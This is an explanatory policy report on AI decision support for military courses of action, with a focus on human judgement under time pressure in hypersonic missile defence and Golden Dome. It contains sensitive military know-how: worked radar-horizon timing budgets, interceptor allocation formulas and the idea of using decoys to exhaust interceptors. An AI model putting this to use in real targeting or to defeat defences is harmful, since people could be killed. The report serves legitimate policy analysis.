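# AI decision support for time-critical military courses of action and human judgement

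## What these systems do and where the human decides

A decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, options or ranked recommendations, but does not act on them. Such systems date from the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026), while many newer ones use machine learning, deriving their rules from large sets of examples. A navigation app works in a similar way, proposing a route while the driver steers. Military systems also help with supplies and maintenance, but the ones relevant here advise people on the use of force.

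The advice is often a course of action (COA), a possible plan for a mission that specifies which forces do what, when, where and in what order. People judge a COA against the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose and limits (for example, stop the missiles but keep enough interceptors for tonight). Choosing among several plans is an old practice that did not come from AI. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the American doctrine on the subject, required the top-level combatant commands to give whoever decides several feasible options and identify the risks.

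Attempts to do this in time-critical engagements are new. In these engagements, the chance to act ends within seconds or minutes of detection. Hypersonic missiles are the usual example. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, notes that they can strike targets hundreds to thousands of miles away within minutes of launch. A launcher about to drive off or a swarm of drones poses a similar problem.

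### One decision, from detection to execution

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo critical of current safeguards, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike on a ground target. It is a useful running example because an air-defence crew goes through much the same steps, but faster.

The first step is detection, for which the software in the imagined case combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from people living nearby. In air defence, militaries regard some automation of this step as unavoidable, since a small crew cannot scan the whole sky by hand. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon call for software that combines radar, video, satellite imagery and intelligence reports and displays results within five seconds of the data's arrival,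 preferably two. People set the confidence threshold for alerts in advance, then decide whether to believe each alert.

Identification involves deciding what an object is and whether it may lawfully be attacked. Software can help with the first question. A machine-learning system labels an object a missile because it resembles the objects marked "missile" in the training data. In the memo's case, the analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian buildings nearby. The second question is a legal one. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* pairs a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which commissioned it. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace a human judgement on whether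 a person or object is a lawful target. Later steps rely on the identification, so an error at this stage affects all of them. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, it may then produce an otherwise sound plan for shooting the airliner down.

An analyst then picks a target and asks for options, and the software pairs the available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the equivalent for an air defender, a display of possible threats beside the friendly units able to intercept them. The gain in speed is clearest at this step. *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the US Air Force's account of its DASH 3 exercise, reports that software produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Humans decide what counts as an option by specifying which forces are free, which areas are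 off limits and what the rules of engagement forbid. Somebody should also notice when a good option is missing from the list, which is probably harder than finding fault with one on the screen.

Comparing the options involves the commander's intent. Software can score each plan for time, fuel, risk to friendly forces and expected civilian harm, and then rank them. But the ranking depends on the weight given to each factor, and somebody chose those weights, possibly a programmer and possibly months earlier. In the memo's case, new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks for plans that use only forces already on station. The software returns one, with a new collateral damage estimate and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the target's escape against greater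 danger to civilians. Better software would improve their estimates, but they would still have to decide how much danger to civilians the target is worth.

Approval can take several forms. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The difference matters when that person has only seconds to respond, because a system with a human on the loop will act if they do nothing. With pre-authorisation, a person sets in advance the conditions under which a system may act or recommend without fresh deliberation. A ship's captain might clear the crew to fire on anything that approaches above a certain speed from a certain direction. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wants commanders to shift between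 such arrangements as tempo and the risk of escalation change. She strongly favours machine speed but leaves responsibility with people.

During execution, software can write the orders in the right format and send them to the units concerned. People still need to watch, because the target may move or civilians may enter the area, and someone must be able to suspend or cancel the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, often with software, and a decision to strike again restarts the sequence.

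### Describing, predicting and recommending

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes software that describes, software that predicts and software that recommends. One system may do all three, but each function leaves the user with a different job.

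"That vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle" is a description. It is true or false now, and a user with time to spare can check it against another sensor. A prediction is harder to check. The ICRC report gives the example of inferring a convoy's destination from its size, direction and speed, and the more troubling one of estimating whether a person is a fighter from his or her social connections. No sensor measures intent. The user has to ask whether the present situation resembles the data behind the model, and an enemy has every reason to make sure that it does not. (Some predictions are safer than others. Physics largely fixes where a ballistic missile will come down, but not what its owner will do next.)

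A recommendation also depends on a goal. In another of the ICRC's examples, the software is 85% confident that the vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and it recommends a long-range artillery strike as the best course of action. The 85% applies only to the identification and the threat. Which action counts as "best" depends on what the designers told the software to maximise and which constraints they left out. A commander can fully accept the identification and still be right to reject the strike.

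Holland Michel worries that complex systems merge these outputs. Where people once took part in each analytical step, they may now see a single proposal that they can only approve or reject. Their decision is then reduced to whether they trust the system. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag because the lack of an alert suggests that nothing is wrong.

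### Advice and weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person decides in advance, and only in general terms, what type of target it may attack, where, and for how long. With a decision support system, a person makes each specific decision. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, but if a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety work on autonomous weapons has therefore concentrated on limits set before launch and ways to intervene, whereas safety work on decision support needs to protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

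In practice, the same equipment can either support a human decision or act on its own, depending on a setting. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Military Times reports that alerts from the Pentagon's proposed threat-detection software are also meant for human-approved, human-supervised or fully automated use. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers now advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it. How a system is classified also has policy consequences. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as excluding decision support.

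Time pressure further blurs the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, even when nobody changes the settings. A crew that must approve every launch within three seconds is formally in the loop, but has time for little more than confirming that the alert looks familiar. Most of the deciding happened earlier, when designers set the thresholds and a commander told the crew when to trust them. A supervisor on the loop with a minute to object might well exercise more judgement. The time available, the information on the screen and whether the person could realistically refuse are therefore better guides to human judgement than the label.

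Some in the industry expect humans to keep moving further out of the decision loop. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports the view of Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, that people will be in the loop at first, but that the aim is for them to start the process and then stay outside it. He was talking about threats that leave seconds to respond, and about building the trust that such a change would need. Epirus has a commercial interest in whether this change happens.

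### Designers, commanders and institutions

If people exercise judgement at several points, responsibility is unlikely to lie at only one of them. Designers choose the training data, the confidence thresholds, what the software optimises and what appears on the screen. Commanders and their operators set the intent, grant or withhold pre-authorisation and approve particular attacks. The ICRC insists that these people are legally responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program.

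The armed services and ministries buy the software, test it, train its users and decide how many targets a shift must get through. They can also record what went wrong. *AI for military decision making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that military units appoint a responsible-AI officer to document flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

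It may not be possible to separate neatly what these systems do from what the human decides. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency in targeting is spread over many locations and networked systems, and that this is a more basic difficulty than a fixable design fault. A commander who approves a bad plan in ten seconds may have had no way to see the assumption that made it bad, and the designer who wrote that assumption may never have imagined that anyone would have so little time to review the plan.

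### Two claims about speed

Supporters of these systems say that software can sort information faster and so give people more time to judge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the official position during the 2026 war with Iran, in a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The systems might also protect civilians, because the law of war calls for attackers to consider the information available to them, and software can get through more of it.

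Critics say that these systems speed up decisions until human approval is a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software structures the choice before the human is involved, and that people under time pressure struggle to verify its output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver".

A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a staff has 20 minutes before the chance to act closes and needs 16 of them to draw up a plan, leaving the commander four minutes to think. If software cuts the drafting to one minute, the commander gets 19, and the supporters are right. But if headquarters responds to the faster planning by sending five such decisions through the same 20 minutes, drafting takes five minutes in total and each decision gets three, one fewer than before the software. The arithmetic also omits the judgement that was part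 of the original 16 minutes of drafting, since people who build a plan learn why the alternatives fail.

In missile defence, supporters have a different argument, which I think is harder to answer unless the software works as intended.

 

The argument for software in missile defence is that without it nobody would reach a usable decision at all. *The missile defense race* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary in favour of faster systems, says that a delay of a few seconds in tracking or sharing data can ruin a defence against hypersonic weapons. That may be true, and it would justify the software, but it would not show that the person who approves the launch is exercising judgement.

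Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and none is enough alone. Calculations from speed and distance can put an upper limit on the time available, but they can't show how people use it. Prototypes and exercises show how fast software works and how evaluators rate its plans, but only in scenarios the organisers chose. Controlled experiments are the best test of whether people catch bad advice, because the researchers know which advice was bad, but the participants are not in combat. Accident inquiries reconstruct real failures in detail, but there is much less of a record of crews that rightly overruled their machines. Wartime use is the most relevant evidence but the worst documented. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that classification limits their analysis, and Wood and colleagues rely in places on educated guesses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence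 in the military domain* (2026) adds that adoption is outpacing testing, so systems are being tested in battle.

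## How much time a hypersonic attack leaves for a decision

The time a defender has to decide depends on where a sensor first detects the missile, how fast the missile flies and how early an interceptor must launch to meet it. Hypersonic weapons shorten warning mainly by flying low, although they are best known for their speed.

### Why low flight matters

The US Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) defines hypersonic weapons as manoeuvring weapons that fly at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or faster. Some are gliders, which a rocket carries to high speed and releases to fly unpowered through the upper atmosphere. Others are cruise missiles, which maintain their speed with an air-breathing engine called a scramjet.

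Like hypersonic gliders, ballistic missiles with ranges of more than a few hundred kilometres reach Mach 5, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a glider travels no faster than a ballistic warhead. But a glider can turn, whereas a ballistic warhead follows a largely predictable curve once its rocket burns out, so a defender can soon work out where it will land. A defender who detects a glider's launch cannot predict its path, and may not know until late which base is the target or which crew should prepare to fire.

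Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a radar can detect high objects from farther away than low ones. A warhead on the usual intercontinental path climbs above 1,000 km and comes into a radar's line of sight from more than 3,000 km away. A glider a few tens of kilometres up stays hidden by the Earth's curve until it is within several hundred kilometres of the radar. The glider can therefore give a radar crew less warning than the warhead, even if it is slower.

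Over intercontinental distances, a hypersonic glider is usually slower than a ballistic warhead. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass launched on the same rocket. Air resistance kept slowing the glider, and one that began its glide at 6 km/s had lost half its speed after 6,000 km. The glider arrived later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and lower than normal, but somewhat sooner than a warhead on the ordinary high arc.

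Tracy and Wright also dispute the claim that gliders are nearly invisible. Infrared satellites can detect the launch rocket and then the glider itself, because friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000 °C. Tracy and Wright conclude that the weapons are an evolutionary development and are unlikely to greatly shorten the time a targeted country has to respond. The Congressional Research Service records the same dispute in Washington. Thomas Modly, then acting Secretary of the Navy, said in 2020 that these weapons had already changed the battlespace, while sceptics replied that enemies with ballistic missiles have long been able to hit American forces and territory.

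The sceptics' argument is good when the target is a country with its own warning satellites, but weaker when it is a ship or an airbase that relies on its own radar or receives satellite data late.

### A budget for the defender

Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, modelled a glider's trajectory partly to calculate how much warning an attack would give. A much cruder calculation is enough to show where the seconds go. Take a glider at a height of 40 km, flying at a steady 2.4 km/s straight towards a radar that stands beside the target, with its antenna 10 m above the ground. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly

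d = 4.12 × (√target height + √radar height)

with both heights in metres. Here that is 4.12 × (200 + 3.16), or about 837 km.

Suppose the defender wants to intercept the glider 200 km out. The glider has to fly 637 km from the horizon to that point, which takes 265 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1.5 km/s needs 133 seconds to get there. If the radar takes another 30 seconds to turn its first detections into a track good enough to fire on, about 100 seconds remain for everything else, including deciding whether the track is real, choosing an interceptor, approving the launch and sending the order.

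Several of the assumptions are generous. They require a radar powerful enough to detect the glider the moment it clears the horizon and an interceptor that is ready to fire. The assumed height of 40 km is also probably too great. Wright and Tracy (2023) calculate in *Hypersonic Weapons* that a typical glider flies at 28 km at Mach 5 and 38 km at Mach 10, so one at 2.4 km/s (nearly Mach 8) would be at about 34 km. That reduces the distance to the horizon to 773 km and the time left to about 75 seconds. The factor of 4.12 also assumes that the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly around the Earth. If the waves travelled in straight lines, the factor would be 3.57, and even a glider at 40 km would leave only about 55 seconds.

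The defender could instead wait and intercept at 50 km rather than 200 km. This gives the crew nearly four and a half minutes, because the glider has further to come and the interceptor has less far to go. But it also shrinks the defended area and leaves practically no second chance, since a glider that gets past is 21 seconds from its target. Existing equipment may force this choice. According to Wright and Tracy, the American SM-3 and Ground-Based Interceptor cannot work below an altitude of about 100 km, and THAAD cannot work below 40 km. Patriot and the SM-6 can work at a glider's altitude, but only at short range.

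A second interception attempt leaves much less time for a decision than the first. If the interceptor misses at 200 km, the glider is 83 seconds away. Another interceptor fired immediately would meet it about 77 km out, but after 30 seconds of discussion the meeting point would be only 49 km out.

Chierici writes in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that people have "virtually no window" to verify the threat. This is too strong when a ready crew faces a lone glider, but it fairly describes the second shot.

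### What earlier detection adds

If satellites track the same glider from 3,000 km away, it has 2,800 km to fly before interception, which takes 1,167 seconds at constant speed. Subtracting the same times for tracking and interceptor flight leaves the defender about 17 minutes. Faster software could at most save part of the original 100 seconds, so in this example the better sensor gives the defender far more time.

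Assuming constant speed overstates the time that satellite tracking gives the defender. A glider doing 2.4 km/s near its target must have been flying considerably faster 3,000 km out. If it averaged 4 km/s over that distance, the defender would have about nine minutes. Many gliders also fly less than 3,000 km. The Congressional Research Service gives China's DF-17 missile a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. If a missile were launched from 1,500 km away, even tracking it from the first second would leave about six minutes at 2.4 km/s.

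The satellites also have to keep track of the glider. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American warning satellites lose a glider once it slows below 3.5 km/s, so they could not follow the one in the example. A newer type should be able to track gliders down to about 1.6 km/s, though this estimate comes from a hypothetical sensor in a 2004 study because little about the real one is public. Launching an interceptor may require even more precise data. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* reports that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is developing satellites for this purpose and plans to have global tracking coverage from 2029, but that congressional auditors think the agency underestimates the risk of delay.

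Imprecise warning cannot guide an interceptor, but it gives a commander time to find out whether a test or a space launch explains the alert, and to settle who has authority to fire. The crew then has fewer decisions to make in the last 100 seconds. That would still be too little time for people to make a plan from scratch. In the DASH 3 exercise, planning took people longer than even the satellite case allows, though the task was different.

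### The attacker's clock

The longer a missile flies, the older the attacker's intelligence is when it arrives. A 1,500 km strike at an average of 1.7 km/s takes about 15 minutes. In that time a vehicle driving at 60 km/h moves 15 km, which is more than enough to take a mobile launcher out of danger or into a village. A subsonic cruise missile at 900 km/h would need 100 minutes to fly the same distance, and the vehicle could cover 100 km.

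A faster missile can therefore give the attacker more time to decide. If analysts expect the launcher to stay in place for two hours, a commander has 20 minutes to decide with the subsonic missile and an hour and three-quarters with the hypersonic one. Whether the commander gets that time depends on policy, because headquarters could instead use a faster missile, like faster planning software, to attack more targets.

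The decision may remain open after launch. Wright and Tracy say that hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre late in flight to switch to a target hundreds of kilometres from the original one. If the missile can receive new instructions, somebody watching the launcher could in principle redirect it, or send it to an empty area if civilians appear.

The attacker can also often decline to fire. If the identification is doubtful, the commander can wait for another satellite pass and accept that the launcher may get away. A defender does not have this option, because the incoming missile will arrive whether or not anyone has decided what to do, and not firing is itself a choice that may kill people on the ground. This is a reason to accept less deliberation in missile defence than in a planned strike, even if the same software advises both.

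An attacker cannot always wait. If an enemy launcher is about to fire on a city, the commander who would attack it faces a deadline close to a defender's. The Congressional Research Service also warns of crisis instability, in which each side thinks it must strike first because the other's fast missiles could destroy its most valuable weapons. Commanders who believe this will feel that they have no time, regardless of the calculated flight times.

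### Each shot, each salvo or rules made beforehand

What a person can sensibly decide in the available time depends on how many missiles are attacking. The table uses the figures above and adds the case of space-based interceptors.

| Situation | Time for people | Decision that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One glider, satellite tracking from 3,000 km | About 9 to 17 minutes | Each shot, with time to consult a superior |
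| One glider, ground radar only | About 100 seconds, probably less | Each shot, if the crew already has authority |
| Ten gliders together, ground radar only | About 10 seconds per glider | The salvo as a whole |
| Second shot after a miss | A few seconds | Rules made beforehand |
| Hundreds of missiles, interceptors in space | Less than a second per missile | Rules made beforehand |

In 100 seconds, a practised crew could compare the track with another sensor's data, ask whether a friendly launch accounts for it and read the software's recommendation. The crew could reject the recommendation if something looked wrong, but would hardly have time to work out an alternative. A telephone call to a distant headquarters might take the full 100 seconds.

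With ten gliders and 100 seconds, a commander approving each shot would have about ten seconds for each, leaving little time for judgement. The commander would do better to spend the full 100 seconds on the whole salvo, deciding, for example, whether to protect the port or the airfield and how many interceptors to save for a later wave. Software can then solve the weapon-target assignment problem, which means dividing the limited interceptors among the gliders to minimise expected loss. The commander still makes the choices that depend on intent but gives up control over individual shots.

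Interceptors in space leave even less time for a decision. An interceptor in low orbit is in range of a given point on the ground for only about seven to ten minutes, Breaking Defense reports, and it can hit a ballistic missile while the rocket is burning only in a window of a few minutes at best. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe a large attack in which the system must match interceptors to hundreds of launches and work out which objects are decoys or debris. They see no time for a person to decide on each shot. The remaining option is to authorise the shots in advance, with a cap on the number of interceptors and a named person who may suspend the permission.

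Rules made beforehand could reflect more careful thought than a crew can manage in 100 seconds, since lawyers, engineers and commanders may have months to debate them and test them in simulation. But the people who write a rule do not know the facts of the attack in which it will apply. For example, a rule to fire on anything above Mach 5 heading for the capital might seem safe when written, but it would also apply to a returning spacecraft breaking up on that course.

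Delegating authority to fire is separate from automating the decision. In *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a panel discussion at CSIS, a Washington research institute, Daniel Karbler, a retired general who once led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants political leaders to delegate that authority to the lowest possible level. A battery commander with clear authority can use the whole 100 seconds, but one who must ask permission spends part of that time waiting. Slow authorization does harm even when there is plenty of time. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

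### Golden Dome's sliding degree of automation

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would connect sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. It could face anything from a single missile to a mass attack, so no single arrangement in the table would suit every case. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that AI would help to quickly present decision-makers with response options.

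On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote him, support the programme and work in the defence industry. They agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in a hypersonic attack, but they object that he has not said who would set the level of automation.

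There is a case for some such slider because a crew that can give one missile 100 seconds of attention can give a hundred missiles only one second each. Insisting on individual approval at that point would lead to more deaths without adding judgement. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece mostly about cyber operations, adds that an enemy may not accept the same restriction, so a human review step can be both a safeguard and a handicap.

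Human checking of alerts is worth most when attacks are rare, which is also when people have time for it. If only one alert in a hundred were a real missile in peacetime, but 99 in a hundred were during a mass attack, firing automatically on every alert would usually be wrong in peacetime and usually right in the attack. These figures are invented, but the share of false alarms is surely higher in peacetime. Chierici, who is generally worried about automation, concedes that a Mach 5 missile produces data so unlike an airliner's that confusing the two becomes less likely. He would still have a person confirm each identification, except in what he calls extreme point defence, the last-ditch protection of a single site.

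One objection is that human oversight then shrinks as the stakes rise. Chierici fears that the steps that establish accountability, such as verifying the target and confirming the order, can break down under hypersonic time pressure. A mistake might also be worse in wartime than in peacetime. Shooting down a harmless satellite launch during a period of high tension could start the nuclear exchange that the shield is meant to prevent.

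The false-alarm argument does not really answer this, because it compares peace with open war. The dangerous period is the crisis in between, when warning officers see unusual activity and nobody knows whether an attack has begun. Raising the automation level then means trusting the software while most alerts may still be false, but keeping it low may leave the crew ten seconds for each missile in the opening salvo if the attack is real. An enemy who learns what raises the level could also exploit it, perhaps by launching cheap decoys until the system switches to automatic fire and uses up its interceptors.

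Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write the rules long in advance and rehearse them, citing Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its radar detections can trigger public warnings within seconds without human involvement, under rules that thousands of real launches have tested. The comparison supports rehearsal more than automatic fire, because a false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily, while a mistaken interception may destroy someone else's spacecraft.

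Moving the slider can itself be a proper human decision if a named commander makes it with minutes or hours to think, rather than the software making it automatically when a threshold is crossed. The permission could expire after half an hour unless the commander renews it, cover only objects on course for defended areas, and cap the number of interceptors the system may use without further approval. In the remarks that Gopalaswamy and Dant report, Guetlein does not specify any of these conditions. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that in October a military task force was still working out how the shield would operate, with another planning session due at the end of the month.

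The first two large Golden Dome tests, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, checked the command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November Holmes said that the command system had "passed with flying colors", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), which adds that specifics are hard to obtain. Neither article reports how many missiles the operators faced, how long they had for each decision or whether anyone changed the degree of automation during a test, so a pass might mean only that data reached the right launcher in time.

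The Pentagon wants a first working version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and the complete shield by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports Guetlein as saying that the 2028 stage will concentrate on an attack by a rogue state or an attempt to knock out the country's leadership. Those attacks could involve only a handful of missiles. If satellites detect them early, people may well have time to approve each shot, and the case for more automation would be much weaker than it is for the mass attack that the 2035 version must defend against.

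## How software generates and ranks courses of action

A radar crew with 100 seconds to act could use some planning software but not others. A computer can divide a few interceptors among a few missiles almost instantly, because the problem reduces to one formula. A language model can write a plan for a ground attack in seconds. A program that learns by fighting simulated battles may need hours, so an air-defence crew would have to train it long before an attack. Somebody always has to turn the commander's intent into numbers or words the software can use first, and many failures begin at this step.

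### Dividing interceptors among threats

Weapon-target assignment needs four inputs: the threats, the value of whatever each threat would destroy, the interceptors available, and the chance that each interceptor would hit each threat. The software looks for the assignment with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same attack happened many times. For interceptors that are all alike, Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a formula that amounts to

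expected loss = v₁ × (1 − p₁)^n₁ + v₂ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ + …

with one term for each threat. Here v is the value at stake, p is the chance that a single interceptor hits, and n is the number of interceptors assigned. Each term is therefore a value multiplied by the chance that every interceptor sent against that threat misses.

Suppose a battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit. One missile is heading for a port with a value of 10 and another for a fuel depot with a value of 4. If two interceptors defend the port and one defends the depot, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 at the port plus 4 × 0.3 at the depot, or 2.1 in total.

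| Interceptors for port and depot | Expected loss | Chance the port survives | Chance both survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 4.27 | 97.3% | 0% |
| 2–1 | 2.1 | 91% | 63.7% |
| 1–2 | 3.36 | 70% | 63.7% |

The computer can find the best split by placing the interceptors one at a time, each where it removes the most expected loss. The first would remove 7 points at the port and 2.8 at the depot, so it goes to the port. The second would then remove 2.1 at the port and 2.8 at the depot, so it goes to the depot. The third would remove 2.1 at the port and 0.84 at the depot, so it goes to the port.

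With these hit chances, 2–1 is the best split if the depot's value is between 0.9 and 10. Below 0.9 the software recommends 3–0, and above 10 it recommends 1–2. Valuing the depot at 6 rather than 4 would therefore not change the recommendation, but an officer who knows the depot is empty has reason to object. However, the operator may see only the recommended split and not the value of 4 behind it. That value may date from before the fuel was moved, and it may be unclear who is responsible for it.

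Doubt about the missile can have the same effect as a low value for the depot. If the identification software gives the second missile only a 20% chance of being real rather than a decoy, the expected value at stake at the depot is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the depot gets no interceptor. An operator looking at "3–0" could not tell whether it resulted from doubt about the missile or a low value for the depot.

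Norkin sets out several other objectives, and choosing one of them can change the advice even if the facts stay the same. A commander might require at least a 95% chance of saving the port. Meeting that requirement takes all three interceptors, because two give only a 91% chance, and doing so doubles the expected loss to 4.27. Software that maximises the chance of stopping every missile would rate the 2–1 and 1–2 allocations as equally good, since that objective leaves out the value of the sites.

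Norkin's version with a cost for each interceptor suits a commander who wants to keep some for tonight. Firing a second interceptor at the port's missile reduces the expected loss by 2.1. If an interceptor in reserve is worth more than that, the software should recommend firing one at each missile and holding back the third. A crew could also save interceptors by firing the second at the port's missile only if the first misses. This gives the same 91% chance of success as firing both together, but uses only 1.3 interceptors on average. Against a hypersonic glider, this will often be impossible because the crew would have only a few seconds after a miss to fire again.

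The formula also treats misses as independent, but interceptors of the same type may miss for the same reason, such as an unexpected turn by the glider. In the extreme case, all the interceptors fired at one missile hit or miss together. The second interceptor at the port then adds no protection, and the expected loss of the 2–1 split is 4.2, twice the calculated figure.

The best plan is much harder to calculate for larger attacks. With ten different interceptors and ten missiles, there are ten billion ways to give every interceptor a target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the numbers grow. Norkin replaces the curves in the formula with short straight lines, which standard software can handle. One set of lines gives a loss slightly below the true minimum and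 another gives a loss slightly above it, so the gap between the two losses shows how far the plan could be from the best one.

Other simplifications can remove options. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which applies a language model to weapon-target assignment, describes software that scores each pairing of interceptor and target separately. The software then either keeps the assignment fixed or revises it at set intervals. It may assign several interceptors to one target and none to a low-priority decoy, but it must assign every interceptor to exactly one target. It therefore cannot recommend keeping an interceptor in reserve, even if the commander has clearly asked for that.

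An attacker can use a similar formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023), each target has a value, and a weapon's risk of interception depends on its flight time. If a target lies more than 15 degrees off a weapon's initial heading, the program sets the chance of interception at 0.9999. This is a convenient way to exclude that pairing, but an officer who saw the number might mistake it for an estimate of the enemy's defences.

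### Testing plans in simulated battles

Ground combat is harder to reduce to one formula because units move, fight and move again. Software can instead simulate each candidate plan, score the result and look for plans that score better.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates and ranks courses of action for a Swedish battalion that has to stop an advancing enemy. The inputs are the available platoons, 14 places where they could go and the enemy's expected routes. Sixteen platoons could be arranged in about two billion billion ways. The program starts with 256 arrangements spread across the possibilities. It creates new ones by moving a platoon or combining two good arrangements, and discards the worst as it goes. With ten platoons, it had to test only about 4,500 arrangements,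 which took about seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

The program takes the losses in each clash from a US Army school's tables, based on the balance of forces and the type of attack and defence. It then scores the whole battle, giving a weight of 1 to enemy strength that breaks through, 0.2 to the battalion's own losses and 0.1 to enemy losses. With these weights, a plan that stops an extra tenth of an armoured battalion's strength scores better even if the defenders lose half a battalion's strength. A commander might accept that exchange at the last bridge before a city but not elsewhere.

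In the simulation, seven platoons were enough to stop sixteen. This is weak evidence about a real battle, because the simulated enemy platoons follow fixed routes however the fighting goes, while a real enemy who found seven platoons on one road would probably try another. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in a simulation, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that uses this method to help small-unit leaders plan an attack. The leader's map application supplies the positions of both sides, and a simulator recreates them on digital terrain. The agent then searches for a way to carry out the mission. Corbett tested the prototype on an attack by a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy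 squad in a mock village at an Army training centre in California. He used one workstation costing $4,000 to $5,000 and set a limit of six hours, roughly how long such units have to plan.

The system could replay a route that the leader had already chosen, but finding a new plan was much harder. For that task, the agent earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if its own squad was destroyed. It gained 0.45 points for each enemy soldier killed and lost 0.50 for each friendly death. Because a squad moving at random would rarely meet the enemy, Corbett also scored each decision along the way, adding 0.002 points for moving closer to the enemy and subtracting 0.0008 for moving away and 0.002 for bumping into an obstacle. Each attempt at the mission lasted at most 5,000 steps.

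Of the five variants Corbett trained, one lacked the bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, one learned in smaller steps, one used a shorter time horizon in training, and one received no reward for individual kills and losses.

| Variant | Training time (minutes) | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 229 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No exploration bonus | 155 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
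| Smaller adjustments | 209 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 212 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills and losses | 211 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five variants finished within the limit, but none reached the ratio of enemy kills to friendly survival that defined success. Only one killed anyone, and it had one of the lowest rewards.

Corbett's explanation is that the agents settled on a local optimum, a plan that scores better than any slight variation but worse than some very different plan. A search that makes only small improvements can get stuck on such a plan.

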